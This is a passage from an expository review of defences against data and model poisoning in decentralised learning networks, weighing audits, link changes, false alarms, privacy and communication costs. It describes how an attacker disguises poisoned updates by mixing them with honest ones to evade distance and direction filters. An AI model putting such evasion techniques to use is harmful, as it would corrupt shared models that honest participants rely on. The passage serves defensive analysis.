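The attacker adapted to the older defences through model poisoning. It trained on poisoned data, then mixed or replaced parts of its update with an honest one to get past filters based on distance and direction. In the traffic-sign test, the disguised update was still six times as long as the honest one. The attacker did not adapt to the audits, because Pan and Tang assume the probes are secret. But two of the three types of image probe are fixed patterns described in the paper, a checkerboard and a shift of whole colour channels, so an operator would need to invent others.

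Without further tests, we can't assume that these audits catch flipped labels. A model that has learned to label 7s as 1s misclassifies ordinary images, but it isn't necessarily unusually confident about noise.

### Changing the links during training

A moving-target defence changes the network during training so that an attacker can't rely on a chosen position. In Voyager, a protocol by Feng and colleagues, a node that detects an abnormal model looks for links to more trustworthy participants. Voyager therefore depends on the same kind of detection as the defences above.

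Changing the links at random does not require detection, but the linear model of spread suggests that it would help little. On a fixed ring of 50 nodes, poison from one node reaches at most seven nodes, including the source, in three rounds. If the nodes swap places at random before every exchange, it can reach up to 27. After those three rounds, each other node already has 97% of its eventual share of the first push, averaged over all possible arrangements.

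Randomly changing the links removes the advantage of a good position, since no node stays a hub for long, but it does so by making every position almost as useful to the attacker as one in a fully connected network. With five poisoned nodes out of 50 and 30 rounds, the honest nodes' average exposure would be 2.95 on the constantly changing ring, whichever nodes the attacker holds, and 3 in a fully connected network. In many fixed sparse networks, randomly placed attackers cause much less exposure, and changing the links would remove this protection.

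A changing network could still help a robust aggregator. An honest node on a fixed ring whose two neighbours are both poisoned never receives an honest model. If its neighbours change every round, it will usually have an honest majority, as long as few nodes are poisoned. However, each node eventually sends its model to many more participants, any of which may try to reconstruct private data from it.

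### What the defences cost

False alarms do serious harm when few nodes are poisoned. In a system of 10,000 nodes, the 0.1% poisoning rate that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic means ten poisoned nodes. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest nodes excludes about 100 of them, so even if it catches all ten poisoned nodes, more than nine in ten of the excluded nodes are honest. The honest nodes it excludes are likely to be those with unusual data, like the one with the photographs of WOW planes, and the shared classifier then never learns from that data.

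Rejecting models also weakens the network. Pan and Tang compare it to cutting links, which slows the exchange of knowledge between honest nodes and can isolate some of them. On a ring, excluding one node leaves a line, and excluding a second, non-adjacent node splits the network in two. Pan and Tang therefore propose putting auditors at the bottlenecks, where a correct decision does the most good, although a mistaken one would also do the most harm.

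These defences weaken privacy in different ways. The SVM network with the K-LID weights exchanges support vectors, the training samples that fix the boundary, through a central unit, so other parties receive real samples. This took 44% less communication than sending everything to one machine and lowered detection accuracy by only 3.07% on average. Grouping gradients reveals no samples directly, but the server must be able to read each node's update separately. Trust scores require every node to have a lasting identity, which rules out the anonymous updates that McMahan and colleagues suggested. Audits between neighbours expose less additional information, since neighbours already receive each other's models.

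Adding links to dilute poison increases communication. For a network of 50 nodes and a model with 1.66 million parameters of four bytes each, a ring sends about 0.66 gigabytes per round and a fully connected network sends about 16. Zhang and Zhu include the costs of links and extra training samples in their formula for the best network, but they consider the full problem too hard to solve. They note that fixed wiring may rule out new connections, and that using fewer nodes means more training at each one.

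A new link can also connect an honest node directly to a poisoned one. On a ring, an honest node far from a poisoned one may receive almost none of its poison for many rounds. If an operator who doesn't know which nodes are poisoned links the two, the Metropolis rule gives the poisoned model a quarter of the weight in the next exchange.
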